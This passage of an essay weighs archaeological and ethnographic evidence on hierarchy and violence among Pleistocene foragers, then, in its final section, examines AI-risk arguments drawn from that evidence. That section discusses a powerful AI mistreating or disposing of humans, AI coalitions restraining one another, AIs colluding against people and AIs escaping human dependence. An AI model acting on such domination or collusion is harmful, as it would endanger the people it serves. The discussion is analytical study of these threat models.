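Large buildings provide the other European evidence. Wengrow and Graeber describe circular houses built between about 18,000 and 12,000 years ago along the edge of the ice from Kraków to Kyiv. The houses had frames of mammoth tusks and selected bones, and the builders sometimes arranged the bones in repeating patterns that had no structural purpose. Olga Soffer, who studied these settlements, called the houses the Pleistocene's version of public works. Their inhabitants exchanged amber, shells and furs over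 long distances.

Building the houses took planning and many people. The houses also suggest that people stayed for a while, since few families would haul mammoth skulls and tusks to build a shelter for one night. Large houses aren't a sign of rank if every household had one. To infer rank, an archaeologist would need to find that some households had bigger houses, more storage or most of the amber, and that these differences lasted.

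The stone enclosures at Göbekli Tepe are more impressive, but they date from about 700 years after the Pleistocene ended. The foragers who built them carved the pillars, some more than 5 metres high, from the hill's limestone and decorated them with images of dangerous animals. Wengrow and Graeber quote the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who conclude from the size of the work that these foragers already had a complex hierarchy before farming. That doesn't follow, because people may have done the work without a ruler, as with Mound A at Poverty Point. The site does show that people without farms could organise construction on a large scale, but not whether anyone did so 50,000 years earlier.

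### Comparing houses by size

Archaeologists who study later periods often use the floor area of each house to estimate the household's wealth, then calculate a Gini coefficient to measure inequality within the settlement. Such measurements could help show whether lasting inequality appeared as soon as people settled down or only later, for instance when land became scarce.

The answer would matter for the Pleistocene even though the houses were built later. If settled farmers who stored food lived for centuries in houses of similar size, settling down need not have made earlier foragers unequal either. Singh and Glowacki's argument would then require more than settled life, and its strongest form relies on rich places that some people could defend against others.

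House size can also hide inequality. On the Northwest Coast, nobles, commoners and slaves often lived under one roof. A village of equally large longhouses would have a Gini of zero for house size even if some of its inhabitants owned other people. A big house may also belong to a big family rather than a rich one.

The method is difficult to apply to the Ice Age because it needs several houses that people occupied at the same time, and most foragers' shelters have vanished. Small samples are also easy to misread, because whether a camp looks equal can depend on an archaeologist's guess about the purpose of one building. A camp with three houses of 20 square metres and one of 60 has a Gini of 0.25. If the largest was a shared meeting hall, the three remaining houses have a Gini of zero.

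### African coasts and lakes

Our species reached Europe late, so European sites are poor evidence of the political setting in which it evolved. The African evidence is older but concerns food much more than rank. Singh and Glowacki report that people were systematically collecting shellfish by about 160,000 years ago at Pinnacle Point, on the South African coast. Whale barnacles from the same site suggest that they also carried home meat from stranded whales. Shell middens, heaps made up largely of discarded shells, appear on the southern African coast by about 130,000 years ago.

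The people who left these remains were skilled foragers. Mussels at Pinnacle Point from 110,000 to 90,000 years ago suggest that foragers there planned their trips and perhaps worked together or used special tools. Foragers at three other South African sites regularly took adult fur seals between 120,000 and 55,000 years ago. Singh and Glowacki cite a review of 21 coastal sites that found shellfish at all of them, sea mammals at eight, seabirds at eight and fish at five.

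Some people also lived beside rich fresh water. Near Lake Edward, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, deposits from 70,000 to 60,000 years ago seem to come from communities that seldom moved camp. The Nile Valley in Upper Egypt had a large population until about 75,000 years ago. Altogether, Singh and Glowacki map 27 Middle Stone Age sites, dating from about 130,000 to 40,000 years ago, where people used dense and reliable foods. Four of the sites have middens.

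These finds refute the old belief that people ignored aquatic food until near the end of the Pleistocene. For chiefs to emerge, people would also have had to stay near the food for much of the year, live there in large numbers, and let one family control access to it. That family would have needed something its neighbours could not easily get elsewhere.

The last of these steps may not hold for shellfish. A salmon run passes through a few narrow places where a family can build a weir and keep others out, but mussels grow along many kilometres of rock, so anyone who dislikes the terms at one cove can often walk to the next. A patron with a mussel bed could therefore take very little, by the same reasoning that limits a salmon chief's demands. Unusually good beds beside a reliable spring might be an exception.

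A midden is also weak evidence of how long people stayed. A heap of ten tonnes of shell that grew over a thousand years needed only 10 kilograms a year, which a small band could leave after a few meals. A large village could also leave the same heap in one generation. Archaeologists can sometimes tell these cases apart from the layers, but not from the size of the heap alone.

### Drowned shores

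Much of the best evidence may be under water, because the sea has seldom been as high as it is now during the past 200,000 years. At the coldest point of the last Ice Age, about 20,000 years ago, it was some 120 metres lower than today. A drop of that size moves the shore 60 kilometres out where the seabed falls 2 metres per kilometre, but only 6 kilometres where it falls 20 metres per kilometre.

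Most people who lived by the sea in the Late Pleistocene lived on land that later flooded. Singh and Glowacki point out that some of the best coastal evidence comes from caves that were close to the old shore but high enough to escape the waves. This probably also skews the record, because a cave can shelter a few families but not a village of several hundred people. Any large settlements would have been on the flat ground that the sea covered.

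Old lake shores and river terraces remain above water, however, and some had food as dense as the coast's. Erosion and shifting rivers have destroyed many of these sites, and far fewer archaeologists have worked in Africa than in Europe or North America. But as inland excavations continue, the flooded coast will become a weaker explanation for the lack of evidence of rank.

### How much silence proves

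None of the 27 Middle Stone Age sites has produced clear evidence of rank. The strength of this evidence against Pleistocene hierarchy depends on how often a hierarchical society would have left signs that archaeologists could recognise.

If a quarter of the societies behind these sites were hierarchical, and each of those had a 10 per cent chance of leaving evidence of hierarchy, then any one site would have a 2.5 per cent chance (0.25 × 0.1) of showing it. Assuming the sites are independent, there would be about a 50 per cent chance (0.975²⁷) that none of the 27 showed hierarchy, even though one society in four had it.

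Now suppose that each hierarchical society's site had a 50 per cent chance of showing signs of hierarchy. If a quarter of the societies were hierarchical, the chance of finding signs at any given site rises to 12.5 per cent, and the chance of finding none at all 27 sites falls to about 3 per cent. Finding none would then be strong evidence that fewer than a quarter of the societies were hierarchical. All of these inputs are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

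If the chance of detecting hierarchy at a site is 10 per cent, all 27 sites would show no sign of it almost 6 per cent of the time even if every society had been hierarchical. By the usual standard of 5 per cent, that result could not rule out any share of hierarchical societies, even 100 per cent. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, it would rule out shares above about 21 per cent.

The low figure seems closer to the truth for the Middle Stone Age. Archaeologists recognise rank mostly from graves, houses and stores, which African sites of this age rarely preserve. Blombos Cave in South Africa has ochre from 100,000 years ago and shell beads from 70,000 years ago, so people there adorned themselves, but without graves nobody can tell whether a few people wore most of the beads. Several of the 27 sites are also close together on the same coast and may record the same way of life, so the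 full set provides fewer than 27 independent chances to find rank.

This weakness in the record does not make hierarchy any more likely, since we would expect a blank record both from a coast where people were equals and from one with a few chiefs who left no tombs. The case for rank in Africa before 40,000 years ago therefore rests on the comparison with recent foragers in resource-rich places. The finds confirm that people used such places, but whether anyone controlled them is still a guess.

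## How violent forager societies were

Archaeologists have better evidence of killing than of who gave orders, because a blow to the skull or an arrow in the spine can leave marks that last thousands of years. Killing can protect equality or undermine it. Boehm argues that bands stayed equal partly because their members could kill a bully. But war between groups can create leaders, because people who fear an enemy may follow a good fighter. War may also have favored the evolution of loyalty, if groups with more loyal members tended to win.

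Estimates of how often foragers killed one another differ greatly. In the best-known figures, war accounts for 14 or 15 per cent of deaths, whereas Lee's count of killings among the !Kung implies that about 1 per cent died violently. Much of the difference arises because researchers counted different kinds of death among different kinds of people.

### The main estimates

The archaeologist Lawrence Keeley wrote *War Before Civilization* (1996) to counter the belief that people without states were peaceful. Our World in Data's *Data review* (2013) reproduces his figures with their original sources. The economist Samuel Bowles compiled a more selective set of cases in *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?* (2009) to find out whether war had killed enough people to affect human evolution. The psychologist Steven Pinker drew on both in *The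 Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). Scientific American's *Was Civilization the Cure for Primordial Human Violence?* quotes his claim that modern states, even those worst affected by war, are "far less violent" than bands and tribes.

Two other studies found less violence. Fry and Söderberg (2013), in *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands*, examined the circumstances of individual killings. Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016), in *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, predicted the human rate of lethal violence from the rates in other mammals and compared the prediction with human data.

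| Source | Sample | Who is in it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeley | 23 peoples without states | Mostly farmers and gardeners, with some settled, mounted and mobile foragers | Average of about 530 deaths per 100,000 people a year |
| Bowles | 8 recent peoples and 15 archaeological cases | Mobile and settled foragers | War caused 14% of adult deaths |
| Pinker | 21 prehistoric sites, plus Bowles's 8 recent peoples | Foragers and some farmers | 15% of deaths at the sites, 14% among the recent peoples |
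| Fry and Söderberg | 148 lethal events in 21 societies | Mobile foragers without horses | 34% of events were between groups |
| Gómez and colleagues | 1,024 mammal species and about 600 human populations | All kinds of society | Predicted 2% of human deaths from all killing |
| Lee | 22 killings | !Kung | 29 deaths per 100,000 people a year |

*Managing the stresses of group-living in the transition to village life* cites Fry and Söderberg as finding that 56 per cent of "all mortality" came from violence within communities and 38 per cent from violence between them. These percentages are shares of killings, not of all deaths, so they don't measure how common killing was. If they were shares of all deaths, 94 per cent of these foragers would have died violently.

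### Annual rates and shares of deaths

Converting an annual rate of violent death into a share of all deaths requires knowing life expectancy. In a population of constant size with a life expectancy at birth of *e* years, one person in every *e* dies each year. If *m* is the annual chance of dying violently, the violent share of all deaths is therefore *m × e*.

Lee's *The !Kung San* (1979) reported 22 killings between 1920 and 1955 in a population of about 1,500. Averaged over the fifty years to 1969, this is 29 per 100,000 a year, nearly three times the United States homicide rate at its peak in 1980. With a life expectancy of 35, the violent share of deaths is 0.00029 × 35, or about 1 per cent. Counting only the years up to 1955 raises the rate to 42 and the share to about 1.5 per cent. Our World in Data labels 42 as the rate before state authority arrived and 29 as the rate afterwards,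 but 29 seems to be the average for the whole fifty years.

The rate for the longer period is based on only 22 killings. If these occurred independently, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 18 to 44 per 100,000. Assuming a constant population is reasonable here, because *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* reports that the !Kung population around Dobe grew very slowly. Most other recent forager populations grew much faster, so the formula is only approximate for them.

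Conversely, if 14 per cent of deaths were violent, the same life expectancy would imply 400 violent deaths per 100,000 people a year, about fourteen times Lee's rate. But Bowles's figures for the individual cases are shares of *adult* deaths. Many foragers died in childhood, mostly from causes other than war, so war's share of all deaths must have been lower.

Figures for two Australian peoples give an estimate of how much lower. Keeley gives annual rates of 160 per 100,000 for the Tiwi and 330 for the Murngin of Arnhem Land, which convert to 5.6 and 11.6 per cent of all deaths. Bowles gives 10 and 21 per cent of adult deaths. The two sources agree if about 45 per cent of all deaths were those of children and almost everyone killed in war was an adult. On that assumption, Bowles's average of 14 per cent of adult deaths is nearly 8 per cent of all deaths, or about 220 per 100,000 a year. This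 is still more than seven times Lee's rate, but the conversion from adult deaths to all deaths removes about half of the gap between Bowles's figure and Lee's.

The conversion fails for the Modoc of northern California. Keeley's rate of 450 would come to about 29 per cent of adult deaths, but Bowles, citing the same ethnography, gives 13 per cent. Some of the disagreement about forager violence therefore comes from how researchers read their sources.

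### How researchers arrive at 14 or 15 per cent

Keeley's average is weak evidence of how violent mobile foragers were. About fifteen of the 23 peoples grew crops or herded animals, and nine of those lived in New Guinea. The foragers include the Piegan, mounted hunters on the Plains, and the Yurok, who lived in settled villages. The highest rate, 1,450, is for the Kato of California in the 1840s and comes from a source about a single war. The three mobile peoples without horses are the Murngin, the Tiwi and the Andamanese. Their average is 170, two-thirds lower than the average for all 23 peoples, though three peoples are too few to represent mobile foragers everywhere.

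Bowles tried to avoid this problem by excluding farmers, herders and mounted hunters, although one of his eight recent peoples, the Ayoreo of Bolivia and Paraguay, gardened for part of the year. He kept settled foragers because he thought people in rich places had probably settled, at least for part of the year, during the Late Pleistocene. He looked at 34 sources and set aside 14 that he found unrepresentative, unreliable or inadequate, though he could re-estimate the figures in three cases.

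Bowles defines "war" as any event in which several members of one group try to injure a member of another. This covers ambushes and revenge killings as well as battles, so his 14 per cent doesn't mean foragers fought like modern armies.

Bowles's highest figure for a recent people is 30 per cent, for the Ache of Paraguay. Fry and Söderberg object that some of the deaths he counts were murders of indigenous people by armed ranchers and settlers. In *Comment on Fry and Soderberg* (2013), Bowles replies that only two of his 23 estimates include killings by outsiders who weren't hunter-gatherers. Leaving those two out lowers the average for the recent peoples from 14 to 11 per cent, and the overall average only to 13. This answers the objection about the average, but it leaves only six recent peoples, with figures ranging from 4 to 21 per cent.

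A few very violent places also raise the average for the archaeological cases. Bowles's summary gives their median as 12 per cent, but eight of the fifteen values he lists are 8 per cent or lower. Leaving out the cemetery of Jebel Sahaba in northern Sudan, at 46 per cent, would lower the mean from about 14 to 11 per cent. None of the cases is older than about 16,000 years, so they cover only the last few thousand years of the Late Pleistocene.

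Cemeteries are a biased sample of foragers too. Bowles acknowledges, citing Woodburn, that immediate-return foragers usually disposed of their dead simply and did not bury them. Skeleton collections therefore tend to leave out the foragers anthropologists consider most egalitarian. Archaeologists may also be more likely to publish a skeleton with an arrowhead in it than one without.

Pinker's prehistoric list includes Crow Creek in South Dakota, where attackers killed about 500 of some 800 villagers around AD 1325. The villagers were farmers, and one massacre is weak evidence of how people usually died. Without Crow Creek, the average for the 21 sites falls from 15 to about 13 per cent. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson, in *Pinker's List* (2013), argues that Pinker's sites are unusually violent and that some appear twice. For example, a cemetery at Vedbæk in Denmark also appears as Bøgebakken.

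Our World in Data checked the original sources and found no sign that Pinker had picked cases to suit his argument, since he used everything in the collections he relied on. The collections themselves could still overrepresent violent societies, because their compilers were looking for evidence of war, and places where nobody died violently rarely appear in books about war.

### 148 killings in 21 mobile societies

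Fry and Söderberg began with the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, the same 186 societies that researchers used to compare the land of foragers and farmers. They kept only mobile foragers without horses or class distinctions. Choosing cases this way was much more even-handed than looking for societies with famous wars. For each society, they read the earliest good ethnography and recorded every killing in it.

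"Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands" counted 148 lethal events, 69 of them among the Tiwi. Three societies had none. Most of the killings were much more like murders than battles. In 55 per cent of the events where the killers and victims were clear, one person killed one other. Fifty events were between groups, and the Tiwi accounted for 38 of these. Without the Tiwi, only 15 per cent of events were between groups. Men killed over women, avenged relatives, and quarrelled over insults or stolen honey, but only two events arose from disputes over borders or resources.

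The results depend on what counts as war. Bowles objects that Fry and Söderberg separate personal revenge from conflict between groups. He counts any case in which several people from one group cooperate to kill someone from another, whatever their motive. Of Fry and Söderberg's 148 lethal events, 60 had more than one killer. Fewer than 60 would fit Bowles's definition, because some victims belonged to the killers' own group. Even by this broader definition, most of the events were not war.

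Fry and Söderberg's counts can't establish how often people died violently, because they don't include the size of each population or the years covered. Four killings in ten years among 500 people would be a rate of 80 per 100,000 a year, while four in fifty years among 5,000 people would be 1.6. *Myths about hunter-gatherers redux* uses the same 148 cases and lists high war mortality in the Pleistocene as a myth, which may be right, but these cases can't establish it.

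The list also misses some killings. Lee found 22 among the !Kung, but the list has only four, presumably because the earliest ethnography mentioned fewer. For the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, it has two, both within one tribe. Bowles points out that A. R. Radcliffe-Brown's ethnography of the islands also describes raids in which the Jarawa killed four members of other tribes between 1872 and 1902. Ethnographers might be more or less likely to record raids than killings within a group, so it is hard to tell which way such omissions distort the proportions.

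Bowles thinks Fry and Söderberg's sample understates war in the Pleistocene because it leaves out settled foragers and skeletal evidence. Every society in it lived under the formal authority of a state, which would have tried to suppress fighting. The Pleistocene climate was also far less stable, and migrations may often have brought together strangers who had no customary way of making peace. Leaving out settled villages is reasonable for studying mobile bands, as it was in Boehm's sample, but not for estimating violence among all Pleistocene people.

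The Tiwi are not obviously an exception to ignore. *Proving Communal Warfare Among Hunter-Gatherers* (Gat 2015) relies heavily on Australia because its foragers fought one another without any farmers nearby. But the Australian evidence is mixed, since Fry and Söderberg found only five killings among the Aranda, or Arrernte. Researchers also disagree about whether the Tiwi were mobile, as Fry and Söderberg classify them, or settled, as Bowles does. The Tiwi are less violent than average in Bowles's sample, so leaving them out would raise his estimate.

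Only three of the 148 killings were executions within a group, which suggests that executions were rare. This is compatible with Boehm's finding that about half of his 50 societies used capital punishment, because a single report was enough for a society to count. If killings caused 1 per cent of deaths, nearly all the victims were men, and 3 of every 79 killings were executions, as in the data with the Tiwi excluded, then groups executed fewer than one man in a thousand. Including revenge killings of known killers, which might also have removed violent men, raises the figure to about three in a thousand. Both figures are below the one in a hundred assumed in the rough calculation for Wrangham's hypothesis.

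### The prediction from other mammals

Gómez and colleagues collected information on more than four million deaths in 1,024 mammal species. On average, members of a mammal's own species caused about 0.3 per cent of deaths. The share was higher in primates and in species that were social and territorial. Because related species tend to be similar, the researchers used the mammal family tree to predict the share for humans, which came to 2 per cent. At a life expectancy of 35, this is about 57 deaths per 100,000 people a year.

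The 2 per cent figure is a prediction, and it is imprecise for any particular species. Chimpanzees and bonobos are equally closely related to humans but have very different levels of lethal violence. The figure also combines infanticide, homicide, execution and war, so a society could match it without any wars.

Gómez and colleagues then found that the share of human deaths caused by violence in prehistoric bands and tribes was consistent with the prediction, and much lower than Bowles's or Pinker's figure. They attribute the difference to including more populations and giving large samples more weight. For example, if 24 of 60 skeletons in one cemetery show violent deaths, but only 9 of 940 in another do, averaging the two cemeteries' rates gives about 20 per cent, while pooling the skeletons gives 3.3 per cent. Pooling prevents one small, violent cemetery from dominating the result, but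 a large, peaceful one can still dominate it.

Recent bands, tribes and chiefdoms were more violent than predicted, while states were less violent. Gómez and colleagues suggest that ethnographers may have better information about how living people die. They also mention denser populations and contact with colonial societies as possible explanations. In *War Scholar Critiques New Study of Roots of Violence*, Horgan published a response from Ferguson, who thinks the results contradict the idea that humans inherited war from the ancestor they share with chimpanzees. Ferguson reads the results as showing that violent death became much more likely as societies grew more complex.

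That reading is plausible, but it holds only if most violent deaths can be detected from prehistoric skeletons. The researchers found no undercount in periods for which they had both skeletons and official statistics. But those periods are much more recent, and their bones are usually better preserved than those from the Ice Age.

### Jebel Sahaba, Nataruk and the older skeletons

The Jebel Sahaba cemetery in the Nile Valley is the strongest evidence of repeated violence among Pleistocene foragers. Fred Wendorf's team excavated it in the 1960s and found stone points among or embedded in the bones of many of the dead. From Wendorf's report, Keeley calculated that 40.7 per cent had died violently, while Bowles put the figure at 46 per cent.

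Isabelle Crevecoeur and colleagues re-examined the skeletons and published their results in *Scientific Reports* in 2021. They dated the cemetery to between about 18,600 and 13,400 years ago and found 106 previously unrecorded injuries. Of 61 people, 41 had at least one injury, healed or unhealed, including women and children as well as men. Because some people had survived earlier wounds, the researchers concluded that raids and ambushes had happened repeatedly, and rejected the older idea of a single massacre.

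The new examination strengthens the case for frequent fighting. It doesn't show that two-thirds of these people died violently, since a healed wound is evidence that someone survived. Bowles lists another burial ground nearby, from about the same period, where only 3 per cent had died in war. Either cemetery alone would therefore give a misleading picture of violence in the Nile Valley.

The evidence from Nataruk, near Lake Turkana in Kenya, is more doubtful. Marta Mirazón Lahr and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2016 that at least 27 people had died there about 10,000 years ago. Ten of the twelve fairly complete skeletons had injuries that the team thought had been fatal. One man had a small obsidian blade in his skull. The team concluded that attackers had killed the group and left the bodies unburied beside a lagoon.

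Christopher Stojanowski and colleagues disputed this in the same journal later that year. They argued that the weight of sediment could have crushed the skulls long after death, and that the bodies' positions looked like deliberate burials, possibly from different times. Mirazón Lahr's team rejected both arguments. The blade makes at least one violent death likely, but the claim of a massacre depends on whether so many people died together. The site also dates from the early Holocene and lay beside a rich lagoon, so even a proven massacre there would be weak evidence of how violent scattered Pleistocene bands were.

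In a 2013 chapter, the anthropologists Jonathan Haas and Matthew Piscitelli reviewed descriptions of more than 2,900 skeletons over 10,000 years old from more than 400 sites. Apart from those at Jebel Sahaba, they found only four skeletons with signs of violence. This suggests that cemeteries full of wounded people were rare.

But most fatal wounds don't leave a mark on bone. Bowles cites studies of arrow wounds from the American Indian Wars, in which fewer than a third of arrows struck bone. Early skeletons are also very incomplete. Even a much more recent Californian collection has only five or six bones per person (12,044 bones from 2,185 people, not counting hands and feet).

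As a rough calculation, suppose that 14 per cent of people died in war, a third of fatal wounds marked a bone, and one marked bone in ten survived. About 14 of 2,900 skeletons should then show a fatal wound, so finding only four would be surprising. If one marked bone in twenty survived, as in the Californian collection, about seven should show one, and finding four would not be surprising. Haas and Piscitelli's survey therefore makes very high rates of death in war less likely but can't rule out 14 per cent.

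There is little evidence from Africa about violence among immediate-return hunter-gatherers, the foragers most relevant to early human equality. *A Late Holocene community burial area* notes that few studies of violence include them. It describes a shared grave of four people on South Africa's western coast, one of whom had a head injury probably caused by an attack. These burials are only a few thousand years old, so they can't show whether people there were killing one another 100,000 years ago.

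### Whether war was common enough to favour loyalty

Bowles compiled his estimates to find out how much loyalty to a group could reduce a person's chances of surviving and reproducing and still spread through natural selection. Selection within a group works against people who risk their lives for it, as it does against the generous people in Boehm's theory. But loyalty can still spread if groups with more fighters win and take over the losers' land.

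In Bowles's model, loyalty can spread only if it reduces a person's expected offspring by less than a certain share, *c\**. For large groups, *c\** = 4*dλF*/(1 − *F*), where *d* is the share of deaths due to war, *λ* measures how much a larger share of loyal members improves a group's chance of winning, and *F* is the share of genetic variation that lies between groups. Bowles uses *λ* = 2 in his main example, though nobody can measure it for early foragers. His median for *F* is 0.075.

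If war caused 14 per cent of deaths, loyalty could spread even if it reduced a person's expected offspring by about 9 per cent. That limit falls to 1.3 per cent if war caused 2 per cent of deaths, and to about 0.6 per cent if war caused 1 per cent. Bowles calculates that if groups did not compete, a trait that reduced expected offspring by 3 per cent would fall from nine-tenths of a group to one-tenth in 150 generations. War would have to cause about 4.6 per cent of deaths to offset that reduction. The dispute over death rates therefore matters a great deal for whether war could have favoured major self-sacrifice, but much less for milder forms of loyalty.

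The model somewhat overstates how much war spread the winners' genes, because it treats deaths in scattered ambushes as if they came from decisive conflicts in which one group eliminated another and took its territory. A raid that killed two men, after which both groups carried on as before, would have much less genetic effect. Even so, the model requires only that some groups fought some of the time, as Bowles stresses in his reply. War need not have been the main cause of violent death.

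War is less closely tied to leadership. Fry and Söderberg expect little war among mobile foragers partly because nobody has the authority to order others to fight. Bowles answers that modern urban gangs are also small, have changing members and lack formal command, yet many of their members die in conflicts with rivals. *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies* describes societies without centralised authority as relying on volunteers for raids and ambushes.

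Frequent war is possible without rulers. In Bowles's cases, war caused about 21 per cent of adult deaths among the Murngin, who had no hereditary chiefs, and about 23 per cent at 30 sites in British Columbia, on a coast where villages eventually had both chiefs and slaves.

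## What arguments about AI take from forager egalitarianism

In a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651) that McCracken reprints in *Contractarianism*, Thomas Hobbes argued that people with no common power over them fight because they are roughly equal. Some writers on the dangers of AI reason from the same equality. One of their arguments is that a powerful AI would have no need to be kind to people who can't hurt it. Another is that many AI systems could keep one another in check, as members of a forager band do. Both arguments can be stated as claims about human prehistory, but they depend on prehistory less than they seem to.

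### Rough parity in Hobbes and Hume

Hobbes wrote that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining others in the same danger. Foragers have used both methods. The Hadza fear a lone man who shoots from hiding, and /Twi's neighbours killed him together. Hobbes thought people were even more equal in mind than in body, because practical good sense comes from experience and everyone gains experience at the same rate.

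Hobbes thought this equality made people enemies. Two people of similar ability who want the same thing can each hope to get it, so each is safer if he strikes first. Hobbes's remedy was a ruler strong enough to frighten everyone. Boehm's foragers start from the same equality but do the ruler's job themselves, as a group. Proof of Ice Age chiefs would not affect Hobbes's premise of equality, which is about human bodies and minds. He believed that many people in America lived without government in his own time, but doubted that the whole world ever had.

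In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined rational creatures so much weaker than us that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Annette Baier explains in *Hume on Resentment* that Hume thought real society requires some degree of equality. These creatures could obey us, give up their possessions and resent their position, but they would have no part in the conventions that create rights, and those conventions would not protect them.

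Hume thought that humanity would require us to be gentle with rational creatures too weak to resist us, though justice would not apply. But he added that Europeans, being much stronger than Native Americans, had thrown off the restraints of both justice and humanity. An AI far stronger than us might likewise have no practical reason to respect our rights, and whether it would still be gentle is a separate question.

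### Kindness among near equals

The argument about kindness can be set out like this:

1. Natural selection made humans kind because their ancestors lived among people who could punish cruelty and reward help.
2. Those people could do so because nobody was much more powerful than everyone else.
3. Humans could neither punish nor usefully reward a sufficiently powerful AI.
4. Nothing else in the way developers make AI would produce the same kindness.
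5. So people should not expect such an AI to be kind to them.

A simpler version of the argument leaves out the history. People often behave well because others can punish or reward them, and humans could not do this to a powerful AI. This version is about present incentives, and the only other assumption it needs is that the AI has no other motive to treat humans well. The version about origins is also meant to explain why humans have such a motive and an AI would not.

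*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks 2023) comes close to the incentives version. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, goes through the ways evolution can produce cooperation and asks whether each would work between people and AI. People return favours, and they help others in order to gain a good reputation. He thinks both motives might work while an AI is about as capable as a person, but that a much more capable AI would gain little from our help. He points out that people rarely cooperate with ravens. Kinship doesn't help either, because we share no ancestry with AI. He also expects competition between groups to make AIs favour other AIs.

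Hendrycks concludes that people and AI would lack the "similarity, equality, and mutual interdependence" that make cooperation beneficial. By equality he means that two parties have similar abilities and can each be useful to the other. Pleistocene foragers could have been equal in this sense even if many of their groups had chiefs.

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) presents an economic model in which anyone can take resources from anyone weaker. Humans have strengths between 0 and 1, and a single AI has a strength above 1. The AI ends up with everything if it always benefits from having more, but some resources remain for people if it wants less than everything.

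This result requires only that the AI be stronger than *each* human, a much weaker condition than being stronger than all of them together. This is enough because nobody in the model can form an alliance. That is a serious omission, since by the same rule the strongest hunter in a Hadza camp could take whatever he wanted from the others. The model is therefore a good guide to AI only if people couldn't combine against the AI, or if combining wouldn't help them.

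*Human Values Are Contingent*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), comes closer to the version about origins. They suggest that early humans needed to work out who was a friend and who was about to betray them. Because one human brain is much like another, natural selection could reuse a person's own brain to imagine what others were thinking. The reuse was imperfect, so we wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. In their account, friendship is "a distant echo of our need for allies in a tribal setting". An AI doesn't start with a brain like ours, so it could not learn to predict us by the same shortcut.

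Yudkowsky and Soares's account relies on alliances and similar brains, and neither requires political equality. A low-ranking chimpanzee needs allies, and so did a commoner in a village with a chief. The argument would therefore not need to change if Singh and Glowacki are right about stratified foragers.

### Coalitions of the weak

The argument about coalitions takes more from anthropology:

1. Among foragers, weaker people combined to restrain anyone who tried to dominate them.
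2. They could do this because no one person was stronger than the others combined.
3. Many AI agents of similar power would be in the same position.
4. The agents would notice an attempt to dominate them and would have reason to stop it.
5. So many AI agents could restrain one another.

Hendrycks also makes this argument, citing Boehm. He describes Boehm's reverse dominance hierarchy and the levelling effect of weapons, since a very light person with a pistol can defeat a much stronger one. He proposes an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AIs and people that would stop any single AI from taking over. He wants developers to build the means for AIs to cooperate openly from the start, because it is hard to add safety later. The internet's designers gave little thought to security, and decades of repairs have not made up for it.

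Hendrycks credits such coalitions with making despotism rarer among humans than among many other social animals. His argument therefore requires that they worked fairly often, but he doesn't claim that nearly all early bands were egalitarian. He also accepts that an AI Leviathan would be useless if one agent were more powerful than the rest combined, and catastrophic if the AIs colluded against people.

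Even if every premise is true, the argument's conclusion covers only AI agents, so they could still collude against people. The coalition would protect people only if its members also treated harm to people as an offence. Forager coalitions did not protect everyone equally. Old Tiwi men dealt with one another as near equals while controlling whom young women married. Hendrycks hopes to avoid collusion by making AIs depend on people, much as coral depends on the algae that live inside it and supply most of its food. He admits that people would have little to offer, and that competition would favour AIs that escaped the arrangement.

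### Near equals who had chiefs

The foragers of Florida and the Northwest Coast had hierarchies even though individuals there were about as evenly matched physically as people elsewhere, so rough parity between individuals does not guarantee political equality. The more often Pleistocene foragers lived in hierarchies, the less reason there is to expect parity to produce equality.

This matters most to the argument about coalitions, because strong people can form coalitions too. Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose (2008), in *Dynamics of alliance formation and the egalitarian revolution*, simulated how alliances might emerge among individuals who differ greatly in fighting ability. In the simulation, pairs repeatedly fight, and bystanders who notice may help one side. Individuals who win together become more willing to help each other, opponents become less willing, and these attitudes fade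 with time.

A coalition's strength in the simulation is its members' average ability multiplied by the square of their number, so numbers count for much more than individual strength. In a band of 30, 29 members together could match a bully 841 (29²) times as strong as their average member. If strengths added up instead, they could match a bully only 29 times as strong.

But the 29 have to join in. In the standard settings with 20 individuals, each bystander notices half the fights and at first has about a 10 per cent chance of joining a fight it notices, so an average fight attracts slightly less than one helper. A small increase in group size, or in how many bystanders notice a fight, can produce a sudden change from no alliances to at least one very strong one.

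Members of the same alliance do about equally well, whatever their individual strength, but members of different alliances can do very differently. Alliances therefore don't necessarily make the whole group more equal. A single alliance that included everyone could form within several generations when newcomers took over the attachments of a parent or role model. Results varied widely between runs with identical settings.

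Gavrilets and colleagues wanted to explain how foragers became egalitarian, but their results also give reason for caution about AI. A hundred agents of similar power might form one alliance that restrains every member, or three alliances of which the largest dominates the others. A chief with armed relatives is an example of the second outcome. We can't predict which outcome will occur just from knowing that the agents are roughly equal.

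Frequent hierarchy is less of a problem for the argument about kindness. If humans became kind in a past full of chiefs, kindness did not need an egalitarian society. But most of a chief's subjects would still have dealt mainly with one another. In a village of 300 with a ruling family of ten, about 93 per cent of possible pairs of people include nobody from that family. The chief also needed followers and could not mistreat all of them. So even under a chief, kindness could have evolved because other people could punish and reward.

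Parental care is a better objection to the premise that kindness needed parity. A baby cannot punish its parents, yet selection favoured parents who cared for their children, because those children carried their genes. Some human tenderness therefore seems to have evolved between very unequal parties. The exception is real but only slightly reassuring about AI, because we are not its children.

### Whether forager slavery supports the warning

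Slavery on the Northwest Coast, where owners could kill their captives, is closer to what the argument about kindness warns of. The owners presumably inherited the same capacity for kindness as everyone else and showed it to their own families, but it did not reliably protect people who could neither retaliate nor leave. Hume observed the same of Europeans in America.

Slavery therefore supports the version of the argument based on present incentives. It also suggests that the version based on origins puts too much weight on whether an AI would inherit anything like human kindness, because even an AI with quite human feelings might mistreat people who had no power over it.

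In one way the comparison understates the danger. Slave owners had a reason to keep their slaves alive because they wanted their labour. If a slave dries 100 baskets of fish in a season and eats 40, the owner gains 60 by keeping him. If better equipment reduced the value of his work to 30 baskets, the owner would lose 10 by feeding him. An AI that could do every job more cheaply than a person would lack even the owner's selfish reason to keep people alive.

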